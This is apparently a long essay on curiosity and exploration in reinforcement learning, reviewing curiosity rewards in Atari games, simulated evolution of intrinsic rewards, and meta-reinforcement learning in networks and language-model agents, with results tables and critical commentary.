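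In *Montezuma's Revenge*, programs with only the random-network reward found up to 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700, above the human average. The programs scored because keys open doors to new rooms, and their scores fell once the objects that gave points were no longer new to them. Burda and colleagues then combined the curiosity reward with the game score and compared the average results in six games.

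| Game | Score and random-network curiosity | Score and prediction-error curiosity | Score alone | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

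The score of 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* was a record at the time for a program that had neither human demonstrations nor access to the game's internal state. But curiosity made little difference in *Gravitar*, *Solaris* and *Pitfall!*, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* a different kind of curiosity reward led to a lower score than no curiosity reward.

The score-alone column also weakens Nagel's example. She cited MuZero, which scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge* when trained on the game score alone, but another program without a curiosity reward averaged about 2,500 points after nearly two billion frames of play. Random play seldom finds the first key, but a program that plays 128 copies of the game at once finds it often enough to learn from. So a curiosity reward helped a great deal in this game, but it wasn't necessary to make progress.

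The experiments provide even less evidence about whether animals have such a drive. A program with a novelty reward may explore a maze much as a rat does, but the rat could be exploring for another reason, such as having learned to associate new places with food. The programs do make an innate drive a more plausible explanation, because they show that a simple one would be enough to produce this kind of exploration.

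Much of the research since 2018 has tried to cope with noise, which Hou and colleagues still describe as an open problem. In their tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents rewarded for learning progress began to earn substantial scores within 20 million steps, while agents using the rival methods took at least 40 million. Researchers have also used curiosity bonuses to train language models.

### Other ways for curiosity to fail

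A curiosity reward can run out. Pathak and colleagues tested a program that had learned the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* on the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319 units. After further training there on curiosity alone, it averaged only 98. The program couldn't get past a difficult point, and everything before that point had become familiar, so it received almost no reward and gradually lost the skills it had. The researchers compare this loosely to boredom.

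Agents rewarded for curiosity can also be shortsighted. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors, and each key opens only one door. Burda and colleagues' program rarely did this, because opening the easier doors earned points immediately, and the curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for losing those points. Once the program had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that dangerous moments kept earning a curiosity reward because they were rare in the program's experience.

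Belikov's agenda lists further failures. A program rewarded for *empowerment*, roughly the number of different outcomes it can reliably bring about, may spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A reward for information about the current state of the world has a similar flaw. Each throw of a fair die supplies ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, of information about how the die has landed, so a program could collect that reward forever without learning anything more about dice. Programs rewarded for developing distinguishable skills may learn only trivial ones, such as waving a robot arm in several patterns that are easy to tell apart.

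Belikov writes that researchers have made some progress toward a universal reward, one that would work across environments, but the existing candidates all fail in characteristic ways. He warns that a program can exhaust or exploit any fixed objective, and suggests combining rewards whose weaknesses differ. For example, a reward for covering new ground could push a program beyond the trivial skills it would otherwise practise near its starting point.

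Belikov doubts that designers can cure toy-camping by changing the agent alone. Even people addicted to video games eventually have to stop because they run short of food or money. He therefore proposes a simulated world of predators and prey in which every action uses energy and only food restores it. A program low on energy would move weakly and erratically, which would reduce its control over what happens next. It would get no reward for eating, but it would have to eat to keep earning its curiosity reward. Belikov has not yet reported results. If he is right, an animal's curiosity may stay useful partly because hunger keeps interrupting it, and a program without needs would be a poor model of a curious animal.

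## Simulated evolution of rewards for learning

A designer who adds a curiosity reward to a program decides in advance that the program will be curious. Researchers can avoid this by having a computer search for the reward. They run the same learning program through a simulated life with each of thousands of different rewards, and keep the one that led to the best result on a separate measure, such as how much food the program ate. If that reward encourages exploring, the drive to explore came from selecting only for food.

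Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed this as a model of how evolution gave animals their motives. They call it the optimal reward framework, and it depends on separating two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. *Fitness* is the score the search gives to a whole life, and stands in for an animal's reproductive success. *Reward* is the signal that the learner tries to increase while it is alive. The best reward is

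r_best = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

Here R is the set of candidate rewards, and A(r) is the learner A, with its habits and limits, using reward r. Each life takes place in an environment e, drawn from a probability distribution P. The history h is everything the learner observes and does in that life, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "arg max" gives the candidate with the highest average fitness.

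The set R has to include reward functions that reward only fitness, so the best function in R does at least as well as those. Good's proof is similar, because adding options never lowers the value of the best one. But this doesn't show whether any other reward function does better, or what it would reward.

### Thirst and boxes

Both experiments in the 2009 paper used a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four connected rooms. The learner kept a table of how much reward it expected from each action in each situation. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, occasionally took a random one, and corrected the table as it went.

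In one experiment, food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied from life to life. Only eating raised the learner's fitness, but a thirsty learner couldn't eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10 percent per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry learner −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, so relieving thirst raised the reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but some rewards penalised it so heavily that the learner didn't eat often enough.

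The second experiment came closer to wanting to learn than the first, which involved wanting water. It replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food. When the learner opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the learner had to eat during that step or lose the food. Each open box then had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. Only eating counted toward fitness. In one version, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In another, the life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

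The search covered 54,000 rewards. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 paper in which Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended the work with Jonathan Sorg, lists those that performed best.

| Learner and boxes | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
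| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A reward based only on fitness would have the same value in all five hungry rows. The winning rewards are higher when a box is half-open, so the learner is rewarded for opening a box whether or not it eats. In the version where food came late, this kept the learner opening boxes during the 10,000 steps when they were empty. It learned where the boxes were and how to get to them, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. A learner with the best fitness-based reward began to learn that opening boxes led to food only after the food appeared.

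Singh and his co-authors describe this as play and exploration, and it resembles Harlow's monkeys opening a latch with nothing behind it. But the reward doesn't depend on what the learner finds out, so the learner would still be rewarded for half-open boxes long after it knew all about them. This seems closer to a drive to manipulate things, from which the learner happens to learn something useful, than to a desire to learn.

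The learner also explored because the best fitness-based rewards included a small penalty, such as 0.01, for every hungry step. Its table started with values close to zero, so any action it tried soon looked worse than the ones it hadn't tried, and it tried those next. Rewards for food with no penalty for hunger did much worse. A small, constant penalty can thus make a program explore without a reward for novelty, which probably fits Hull's drive theory.

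### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

Rewarding fitness isn't the best way to produce it, and the 2010 paper's foraging experiment helps to explain why. A simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird sees a worm only when they are on the same square.

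The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model assumes that whatever the bird observes now is all that matters. It can't represent the fact that the bird has just checked a corridor and found it empty. If the bird has found a worm somewhere before, the model keeps predicting that there may be one there now. Singh and colleagues gave it rewards of the form

reward = β_F × fed + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

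where "fed" is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is therefore larger for actions it has neglected. In 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for food ate about one worm on average, because it kept returning to the same place. A bird moving at random ate about 61. The best reward the search found led to about 409, with a weight of 0.147 on food and 0.989 on neglected actions.

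This is a better candidate for a desire to learn than the boxes, because the bird goes where its information is most out of date. The match still isn't exact, because the bonus measures elapsed time rather than knowledge and would be just as large in a world where nothing ever changed.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that a reward that differs from fitness helps because the learner is limited. He tested the foraging bird against one that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal. Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the extra memory ate about 1,150 worms per 10,000 steps with food as its only goal, while the bird without it ate about 750 with the best reward. The drive to revisit neglected places made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

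Sorg also varied how many steps ahead a bird could plan. In this version, the bird could always see the worm and never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to find a way to eat. Rewarding neglected actions didn't help at all if the bird could plan eight or more steps, as Good's theorem would lead one to expect of an ideal planner. If the bird couldn't plan, it acted randomly whatever the reward. Between these extremes, rewarding neglected actions helped, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

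The third limit is lifespan. In another of Sorg's simulations, a learner could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm to a pond and exchange it for a fish worth 1. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, the reverse of their true values, because the learner would not have had time to benefit from learning to fish. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward strongly favoured fish and penalised eating worms. A learner whose reward kept fish and worms in their true order didn't do better by fishing until lives reached about 40,000 steps.

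Whether to try an unknown slot machine also depends on how many turns are left. But the search has already fitted the fishing learner's rewards to its lifespan, so the learner doesn't calculate how long it has. A short-lived learner dislikes the thing that would take too long to master. If evolution works like this, short-lived animals would probably put less effort into skills that take long to learn, although these simulations can't show whether they do.

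These results support Nagel's idea that curiosity substitutes for calculations that an animal can't do, but they also show that other rewards can substitute for them. In one of Sorg's worlds, the shortest way to food led through a dark room where the learner couldn't tell two squares apart, and its model was too simple to work out what was happening. A learner rewarded only for food kept walking in and out on the same side. The best reward included a large penalty (−0.963) for going where the model's predictions were persistently wrong and only a small bonus (0.047) for doing things the learner had rarely done. With this reward, the learner took the long way round and ate more than six times as often.

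Curiosity rewards based on prediction error, like the one Pathak and colleagues used, encourage an agent to go where its predictions fail. Sorg's search found nearly the opposite, a penalty that Sorg compares to anxiety. The penalty makes sense for this learner, which could never have learned to predict the room, however long it stayed. A learner with a better model might have gained from investigating. The wild orangutans seemed both interested and wary, and a search like Sorg's can produce either tendency, depending on what the learner can learn.

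Sorg also describes a learner that tracks its uncertainty about its environment but, unlike a Bayes-adaptive planner, can't take that uncertainty into account when it plans. He proves that it will explore efficiently if its reward includes a suitable bonus for going where its uncertainty is greatest. This bonus does depend on what the learner has yet to find out, but Sorg derived it himself instead of finding it through a search, so his proof explains why a desire to learn would be useful, not how it could arise.

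### A difference of degree

Singh and his co-authors conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they are connected to fitness, with no clear boundary between them. In their simulations, eating is closely connected to fitness, drinking less so, and opening an empty box less still. Even the most direct rewards are only predictors of success. Sex, for example, is more closely connected to having descendants than childhood play is, but it isn't the same as having descendants. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels made a related argument that people who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, but people who don't are better off also wanting things like food and sex.

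This seems right about why rewards exist, but it doesn't remove the distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. A learner rewarded only for eating also learned to open boxes, because food followed. If the boxes stayed empty for good, it would have no reason to keep opening them, but a learner rewarded for opening them would still have one. The two learners have different motives, even if both rewards belong on one scale of distance from fitness. In terms of Baldassarre's distinction between function and mechanism, the scale describes function, while whether an animal wants to know something for its own sake is a question about mechanism.

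In the food-late version of the experiments, the reward for opening boxes is innate to the learner, because it is in place before the learner takes its first step. But it also emerged from the search, because the fitness score doesn't count opened boxes and no designer chose to reward opening them.

Singh and colleagues also think the evidence from animals and children favours a built-in drive, partly because children explore very soon after birth. Their simulations can't add much to this evidence, because every candidate reward was fixed from the start of life. The search didn't include the option of building in nothing and letting a liking for discovery develop through experience.

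### Learning to be curious too late

Such a liking could perhaps develop through ordinary reinforcement learning. An animal that often gets food after exploring might come to enjoy exploring. But it would probably become curious too late, because curiosity is most useful when an animal is young and has the most left to learn. Young animals do tend to be more curious than older ones, as they were among the wild orangutans.

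The boxes are an extreme case of the problem. When food appeared only halfway through life, a learner that valued only food could not learn before then that boxes mattered. Childhood may be somewhat similar for animals whose parents feed them, since their own exploring brings in little food at that age.

The timing argument is weaker if the learning is fast. On Murayama's account, a few rewarding discoveries can do much to create a desire to learn, and an infant could have that many in a morning. The argument still makes it likely that selection would favour some inborn interest in new things, but it gives less reason to think that this interest must be strong. The fact that curiosity would be useful early in life also doesn't show that evolution provided it.

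### Searching with less guidance

The 2009 search tried every candidate on a list, which is slow and works only for short lists. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, which keeps the better programs in a population and varies them over many generations. The programs here were rewards for the world with food and water. Given the same information about hunger and thirst, the evolved reward led to higher fitness than the best one on the original list. Fitness rose slightly further when the reward could also depend on the learner's position. Niekum then added up to four irrelevant random numbers as inputs, which slowed evolution only a little. This suggests that a search can find what is worth rewarding on its own, at least in a very small world.

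Other researchers have let the reward change during the learner's life. One of Sorg's algorithms continually adjusts the reward to improve the learner's results on the designer's goal. A drive that appeared this way would have emerged during the learner's life, though the designer's goal would still have guided it.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved a timetable of motives. The learner's reward at time t in its training was

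reward = task reward + 0.003 × [α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × closeness]

Agency is 1 whenever an action changes the learner's position, its direction or what it is carrying, and 0 otherwise. Novelty is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has been in its current state. Closeness increases as the learner gets nearer to the goal. The search set the three weights at five points in training, which makes 15 numbers. It trained a new learner with each candidate timetable of weights and rated the timetable only by the learner's score on the task. Four evolutionary algorithms each produced a timetable this way, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then used each timetable to train learners from ten random starting points.

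| Reward | Average score, key and door | Average score, three-room corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |

In both tasks, novelty was the dominant added motive early in training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba had taken a different order from developmental psychology: agency, then novelty, then closeness. The result fits the timing argument, since curiosity dominated when the learner knew least.

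The evidence is weak, though. The best score on the first task was 0.744, with a standard deviation of 0.083, so the advantage over task reward alone is no larger than the typical variation between runs. On the second task, none of the searches improved on its initial batch of candidates. Two of the resulting timetables led to a score of zero in seven of the ten runs, probably because the search tested every candidate from a single starting point and picked some lucky ones. The weights also couldn't be negative, so the search could produce a learner that ignored novelty but not one that disliked it, whereas Sorg's search produced a dislike of places his learner couldn't predict.

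### Who chose the goal?

A reasonable objection is that these drives emerged only because the experimenters made it easy. They decided what counted as fitness and which rewards the search could consider. Singh and his colleagues say that they chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile. They included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected the foraging bird to need something like it. The search then had to find only two weights, one for food and one for the bonus.

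This limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because the search could have set the weight on neglected actions to zero or below, and instead made it almost seven times the weight on food. Niekum's search was far less constrained and still found a better reward than fitness alone, but the useful desire in that experiment was for water. None of these experiments produced a desire to learn without a built-in measure of novelty or change, so they are much better evidence that selection would strengthen such a desire than that it could create one from nothing.

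In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that a program can hardly be said to have agency of its own if an engineer gives it its goals. Adding a curiosity reward doesn't help, because it only replaces one human-designed goal with another. Attributing an animal's rewards to evolution is more realistic, but in their view it only defers the problem. Some theories trace reward to bodily needs, such as keeping temperature within limits, and then trace those limits to evolution. But evolution can't begin until something maintains and copies itself, and it doesn't explain where that came from.

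Hamidi and Deacon propose two chemical processes as a starting point. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone soon exhausts what it depends on. If the container forms around the reacting molecules, each process can preserve the conditions the other needs, and the combined system can repair itself when damaged. Hamidi and Deacon regard this as the simplest system that acts on its own behalf, but acknowledge that it falls well short of explaining agency in animals with brains.

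Their argument about the origin of agency, even if correct, doesn't seem to undermine the explanation of curiosity. One can explain why monkeys like puzzles without explaining how life began. The regress matters more to the question of whether a program could ever have goals that are truly its own.

They also point out that evolution keeps whatever survives and reproduces well enough, even if a better design is possible, and that some traits spread by chance. The framework's formula for the best reward leaves this out. A species could lack a curiosity drive that would have helped it, or keep one that is stronger than it needs, so even a perfect calculation of the best reward would not tell us which motives an animal actually has.

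Hamidi and Deacon also discuss theories in which patterns of activity in a single brain copy themselves, vary and compete, a kind of evolution within one lifetime. They suggest that this process could select rewards as well as actions. If so, an animal could acquire a new basic motive during its life, and the search that Singh and colleagues compared to evolution might partly take place in its brain. These mechanisms are still hypothetical, and Hamidi and Deacon don't claim to have shown how one would start.

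## Agents trained on task reward alone

In meta-reinforcement learning, a program is rewarded only for its task and not for finding things out, so any habit of seeking information must come from its training. It also lacks the measure of novelty or change that designers gave to the simulated searches that came up with a reward for exploring. Several research groups report that programs trained this way do seek information. It is less clear whether this counts as a desire to learn, and how much exploration the researchers supplied by other means.

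### How exploring comes to pay

Reinforcement learning strengthens the choices that came before a high total reward. In Duan and colleagues' set-up, the total covers every attempt at a task, and the network keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. Suppose the network happens to try an unfamiliar slot machine on its third pull, finds that it pays well and stays with it. The high total strengthens both the choice to try the machine and the choice to stay. As in the two-option example, early experiments gain more than they lose on average, so the network makes more of them over thousands of rounds.

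If this training works perfectly, the network will choose as an ideal Bayesian planner would on the kind of problem it trained on, according to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In practice, training only approximates this. Duan and colleagues compared their network with the Gittins index and with a greedy rule that always plays the machine with the best record and assumes an untried machine pays out half the time. The table gives average winnings over 1,000 sets of machines.

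| Game | Greedy rule | Trained network | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines, 10 pulls | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 77.1 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 402.8 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

Over ten pulls, the greedy rule does about as well as any other strategy, so a good score in a short game is little evidence of deliberate exploration. In the longest game, the network won about 36 coins more than the greedy rule and 25 fewer than the Gittins index. The same kind of network matched the index when the researchers trained it to copy the index's choices, so it was capable of a strategy that good, but training on reward had not produced one.

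Duan and his co-authors also trained networks to find a target in a small maze that stayed the same for two attempts. Successful runs took about 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. Occasionally the network searched again on the second attempt after finding the target on the first. The researchers attributed this to forgetting, though an observer might have taken it for curiosity.

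The clearest result comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a network gets five pulls on eleven slot machines. One of the first ten machines pays 5 coins and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the 5-coin machine, so 0.2 means machine two. On the first pull, one of the first ten machines pays 1.4 coins on average and the eleventh pays 0.55. The network learned to pull the eleventh once, giving up 0.85 coins on average, and then pull the 5-coin machine four times. This earns 20.55 coins on average, whereas trying the first ten machines in turn until the 5-coin one turns up earns 11.

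The eleventh machine never gives the highest payout, so the only reason to choose it is the information it provides. Choosing it for that reason is close to the definition of a desire to learn, and nobody rewarded the network for gaining information.

Another of their experiments looks more impressive but is weaker evidence of a desire to learn. In 1949 Harry Harlow showed monkeys two objects at a time, one of which always had food under it, and replaced both objects after a set number of trials. Practised monkeys guessed once with each new pair and were then right every time. The network did the same with pairs of photographs it had never seen. This is good evidence that the network can learn, but not that it wants to, because either first guess reveals the answer and the network never has to choose an action for the information it will provide.

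### The claim that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge and learning, can arise because they help an agent maximise some ordinary reward. A squirrel that only wants to be less hungry still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them and remember where they are. Some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may meet a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain could hold in advance all the knowledge needed for every possible life, so the rest has to be learned.

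On this view, a desire to learn needs no reward of its own. Silver and colleagues also expect many different rewards to lead to similar abilities, much as Bostrom expected agents with different goals to want some of the same things. Their best example is AlphaZero, which discovered new openings in the board game Go and learned to play safe when ahead, though it was rewarded only for winning.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that Silver and his co-authors offer no specific evidence, and keep asserting that reward is enough because the abilities we observe are consistent with it. The complaint is fair, because almost any behaviour is consistent with maximising some reward. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding it directly, but say they are making the stronger claim that ordinary rewards, chosen for other purposes,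 are enough. That claim can be tested, at least for information-seeking, and it passes one small test in the experiment with eleven machines.

A larger test could hardly refute the hypothesis, however, because it concerns an agent that is already good at maximising reward, perhaps by methods that nobody has discovered yet. If a trained program doesn't explore, one can always say that it wasn't good enough. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and the one that proposed the optimal reward framework, in which limited learners often did better on the designer's measure when they were rewarded for something else. The two positions are compatible, but squirrels are limited learners, so the second may describe them better.

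*Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the hypothesis altogether and traces it to the self-interested "economic man" of political economy and to radical behaviourism. Those origins don't show whether training on reward makes agents explore.

### Three conditions

Rentschler and Roberts tried to pin down when it does. They proposed that an agent trained purely to maximise its task reward will explore if three conditions hold:

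1. The same task recurs, so that what the agent learns early is useful later.
2. The agent remembers earlier attempts.
3. Training gives early choices credit for rewards that come much later.

The agent was a version of Llama 3.2, a language model with about three billion weights, retrained to estimate how much each action was worth. It played two games. In one, it chose among three slot machines, and after each pull there was a fixed chance that all three would get new odds. In the other, it crossed a small frozen lake with holes in it. Reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t, so a four-step route scored 0.25 and a ten-step route 0.1. After each crossing there was a fixed chance of a new map.

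All scores are scaled so that 0 is the average score of an agent acting at random and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the answer. The first experiment varied how long each task lasted. The slot machine tests also included two standard rules, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling chooses machines by making random guesses about their odds.

| Average attempts before the task changes | Trained agent, slot machines | Thompson sampling, slot machines | Epsilon-greedy, slot machines | Trained agent, frozen lake |
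|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.050 |

They then kept the average at 30 attempts and shortened the agent's memory, measured in tokens, the units in which a language model reads its input.

| Memory, in tokens | Slot machines | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
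| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The agents needed a longer memory on the lake because each crossing takes many steps. The higher slot machine score at 256 tokens may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap.

In the third condition, the researchers changed the discount factor between attempts from 0.9 to 0, so training ignored any reward after the current attempt. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 on the lake but hardly changed on the slot machines, where an attempt is a single pull. By Good's reasoning, such an agent has no reason to learn anything, yet it still varied its choices at first and became more consistent later.

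### Exploring by guesswork

Rentschler and Roberts call their explanation *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. In real Thompson sampling, the agent randomly guesses each machine's chance of paying, within the range consistent with its evidence, and plays the machine with the highest guess. Suppose one machine has paid on six of ten pulls and another is untried. If all chances of paying were considered equally likely beforehand, the first machine's expected chance is 58 percent and the second's is 50. An agent that compared these averages would never try the second machine. A Thompson sampler would try it about 42 percent of the time, because its guesses for an untried machine vary widely. If the second machine then failed ten times in a row, the sampler would pick it about once in 500 pulls.

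A network like this one normally learns the average reward for each action, which would not produce such variety. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that when a language model reads a long and messy history, its estimates vary almost as if it had drawn them at random, and vary more when it has little evidence. They admit they have no theoretical proof of this, but they show that the agent's early choices on the same machines differed from trial to trial and later became more uniform. However, they had filled the agent's memory with a different random history before each trial, so some of the early variety may reflect those histories rather than anything like sampling.

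Even if the account is right, it describes exploration without a desire to learn. A Thompson sampler picks the machine that pays best on its current guess, regardless of what the pull will teach it. It could never choose Wang's eleventh machine, which isn't the best payer under any guess. When Wang and colleagues tried Thompson sampling on that problem, it searched through the ordinary machines instead. So training probably does have to credit early choices with later rewards to produce information-seeking in the stricter sense.

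### What the scores leave open

Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by total reward, reasoning that agents that explore find better strategies. But an agent can explore and still earn no reward. In their table, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, which explore by design whatever the task, also scored about zero when the machines changed after every pull, because nothing an agent found out was of any use. The trained agent may therefore have stopped exploring, or it may have explored just as much to no benefit. Removing memory creates the same ambiguity, since an agent that forgets each result at once will score like a random one however much it explores. The results are good evidence that exploring increases reward only with recurring tasks and a memory, which follows from the theory anyway. They are weaker evidence that agents stop exploring without them.

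A record of where the agent went on one map of the lake is more direct evidence, but it doesn't clearly support the researchers' interpretation. They describe wide exploration in the first three attempts and a narrower search later. However, the agent spent 85 percent of its time in those early attempts on the starting square and one square next to it, compared with 73 percent in the late ones. Some of that time was spent walking into walls, which the researchers count among the agent's worst failures. Time in holes did fall from about 9 percent to almost nothing, so the agent had certainly learned something about the map, though it could have learned this by falling in.

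*Exploitation Is All You Need* is also a misleading title. The objective contained only exploitation, but the researchers supplied exploration through the training data, which came from agents that chose every action at random. The network never had to learn that trying things is worthwhile, because its data already contained plenty of examples of what happens after each action.

For most of their slot-machine training, Wang and colleagues similarly used a term that favoured unpredictable choices, gradually reducing it to zero. Without it, the network might have settled on an ordinary machine before learning how the eleventh was useful.

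The trained behaviour is still emergent in the sense used here. Random choices provide variety for the task reward to select from, as random mutations do in evolution, but they are not themselves a goal of learning. Going straight to the eleventh machine was far more specific than the random choices the network had trained with. Still, "task reward alone" slightly overstates the reward's role, and it matters how much luck the random phase needs to produce behaviour worth selecting.

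### Language models with several attempts

The newest experiments apply the idea to language models that act in an environment. In December 2025, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, presented a method called LaMer, in which a model gets three attempts at the same problem. After a failure it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and reads this and the record of the attempt before trying again. Training credits each choice with rewards from later attempts as well as the current one. For a choice in the first attempt, the credit is

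rest of attempt 1 + 0.6 × attempt 2 + 0.36 × attempt 3

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights, on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. For comparison, they also trained it with four ordinary methods that credit only the current attempt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with their method and with the best of the four.

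| Game | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

LaMer's advantage after three attempts is about 12, 19 and 14 points. (The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, with the last two games swapped.) In Minesweeper and the shop, it does worse on the first attempt, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early success to gather information. By LaMer's own measure, the later gains outweigh this loss. If a win counts as 1, its Minesweeper score is 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60, compared with about 0.54 for the best ordinary method. If only the first attempt counted, the ordinary method would be ahead.

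Part of the gain probably comes from something other than the information-seeking LaMer appears to show. The ordinary methods never trained the model to use a record of its failures, so LaMer may be better at correcting mistakes without being any better at looking for information. Sokoban supports this explanation, because the whole puzzle is visible from the start and LaMer still gained 12 points. Without the written reflections, its success rate there dropped from 55.9 to 34.8 percent, below that of the ordinary method.

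Jiang and colleagues also counted how many different sequences of actions each model produced on the same problem. LaMer's model produced more than the ordinarily trained model but fewer than the model before either kind of training. LaMer therefore preserved some of the variety that ordinary training removes, and the phrase "induces exploration" overstates this result. Variety is also not the same as information-seeking. The untrained model varied its actions the most, yet it solved fewer than one in ten Minesweeper problems within three attempts.

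### When rewards are rare

An agent can learn that exploring leads to reward only if it sometimes finds something useful and then uses it to get a reward. If rewards are rare, the agent gets nothing for finding the right place until it can use what is there, and it can't practice using it until it has found the right place.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, first released in 2020, responded by putting an explicit reward for information back in. One network explores and another then does the task. The exploring network's added reward is the difference between two prediction errors:

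information reward = error given only the agent's experience − error given the identity of the task

If knowing the task would improve the prediction, the agent can learn something from the observation about which task it faces. If the observation is pure noise, knowing the task doesn't help, so the errors cancel and the reward is close to zero. This deals with the noisy television problem, at least in a simple test. In a region of random noise, the second error averaged 1.312 late in training, but the reward averaged −0.006.

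On simulated robots that earned reward only near the right position or speed, Duan and colleagues' method worked when the robot was a point moving on a plane but failed on more complex bodies. Zhang and colleagues' system did much better, and its results dropped sharply when they removed the information reward. That drop is better evidence for the reward's effect than the comparison with Duan's method, because the two systems also differed in other ways. Zhang's system has an innate desire for information as a means, since the reward covers only information that helps to identify the task, and the designer has to supply the task's identity during training.

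The 2025 experiments succeed with reward only at the end, but in conditions where success isn't rare. The lake map that Rentschler and Roberts illustrate has 16 squares, so agents moving at random should reach the goal fairly often. Before any training on these tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 4.5 percent of Minesweeper problems and 1.4 percent of shopping tasks on its first attempt. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, random play hardly ever reaches the first key. The newer results therefore don't contradict MetaCURE. They suggest that a task reward can turn occasional lucky exploration into a regular strategy, and that a language model initially succeeds more often than an untrained network, probably because its training text contains so many descriptions of people looking for things.

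### A habit or a desire?

In Wang's task, the informative machine was always number eleven, so the network could have learned a fixed routine of pulling eleven first and then pulling the machine indicated by eleven's payout. To an outsider, the agent would seem to be giving up reward for information, but it could follow this routine without representing information at all.

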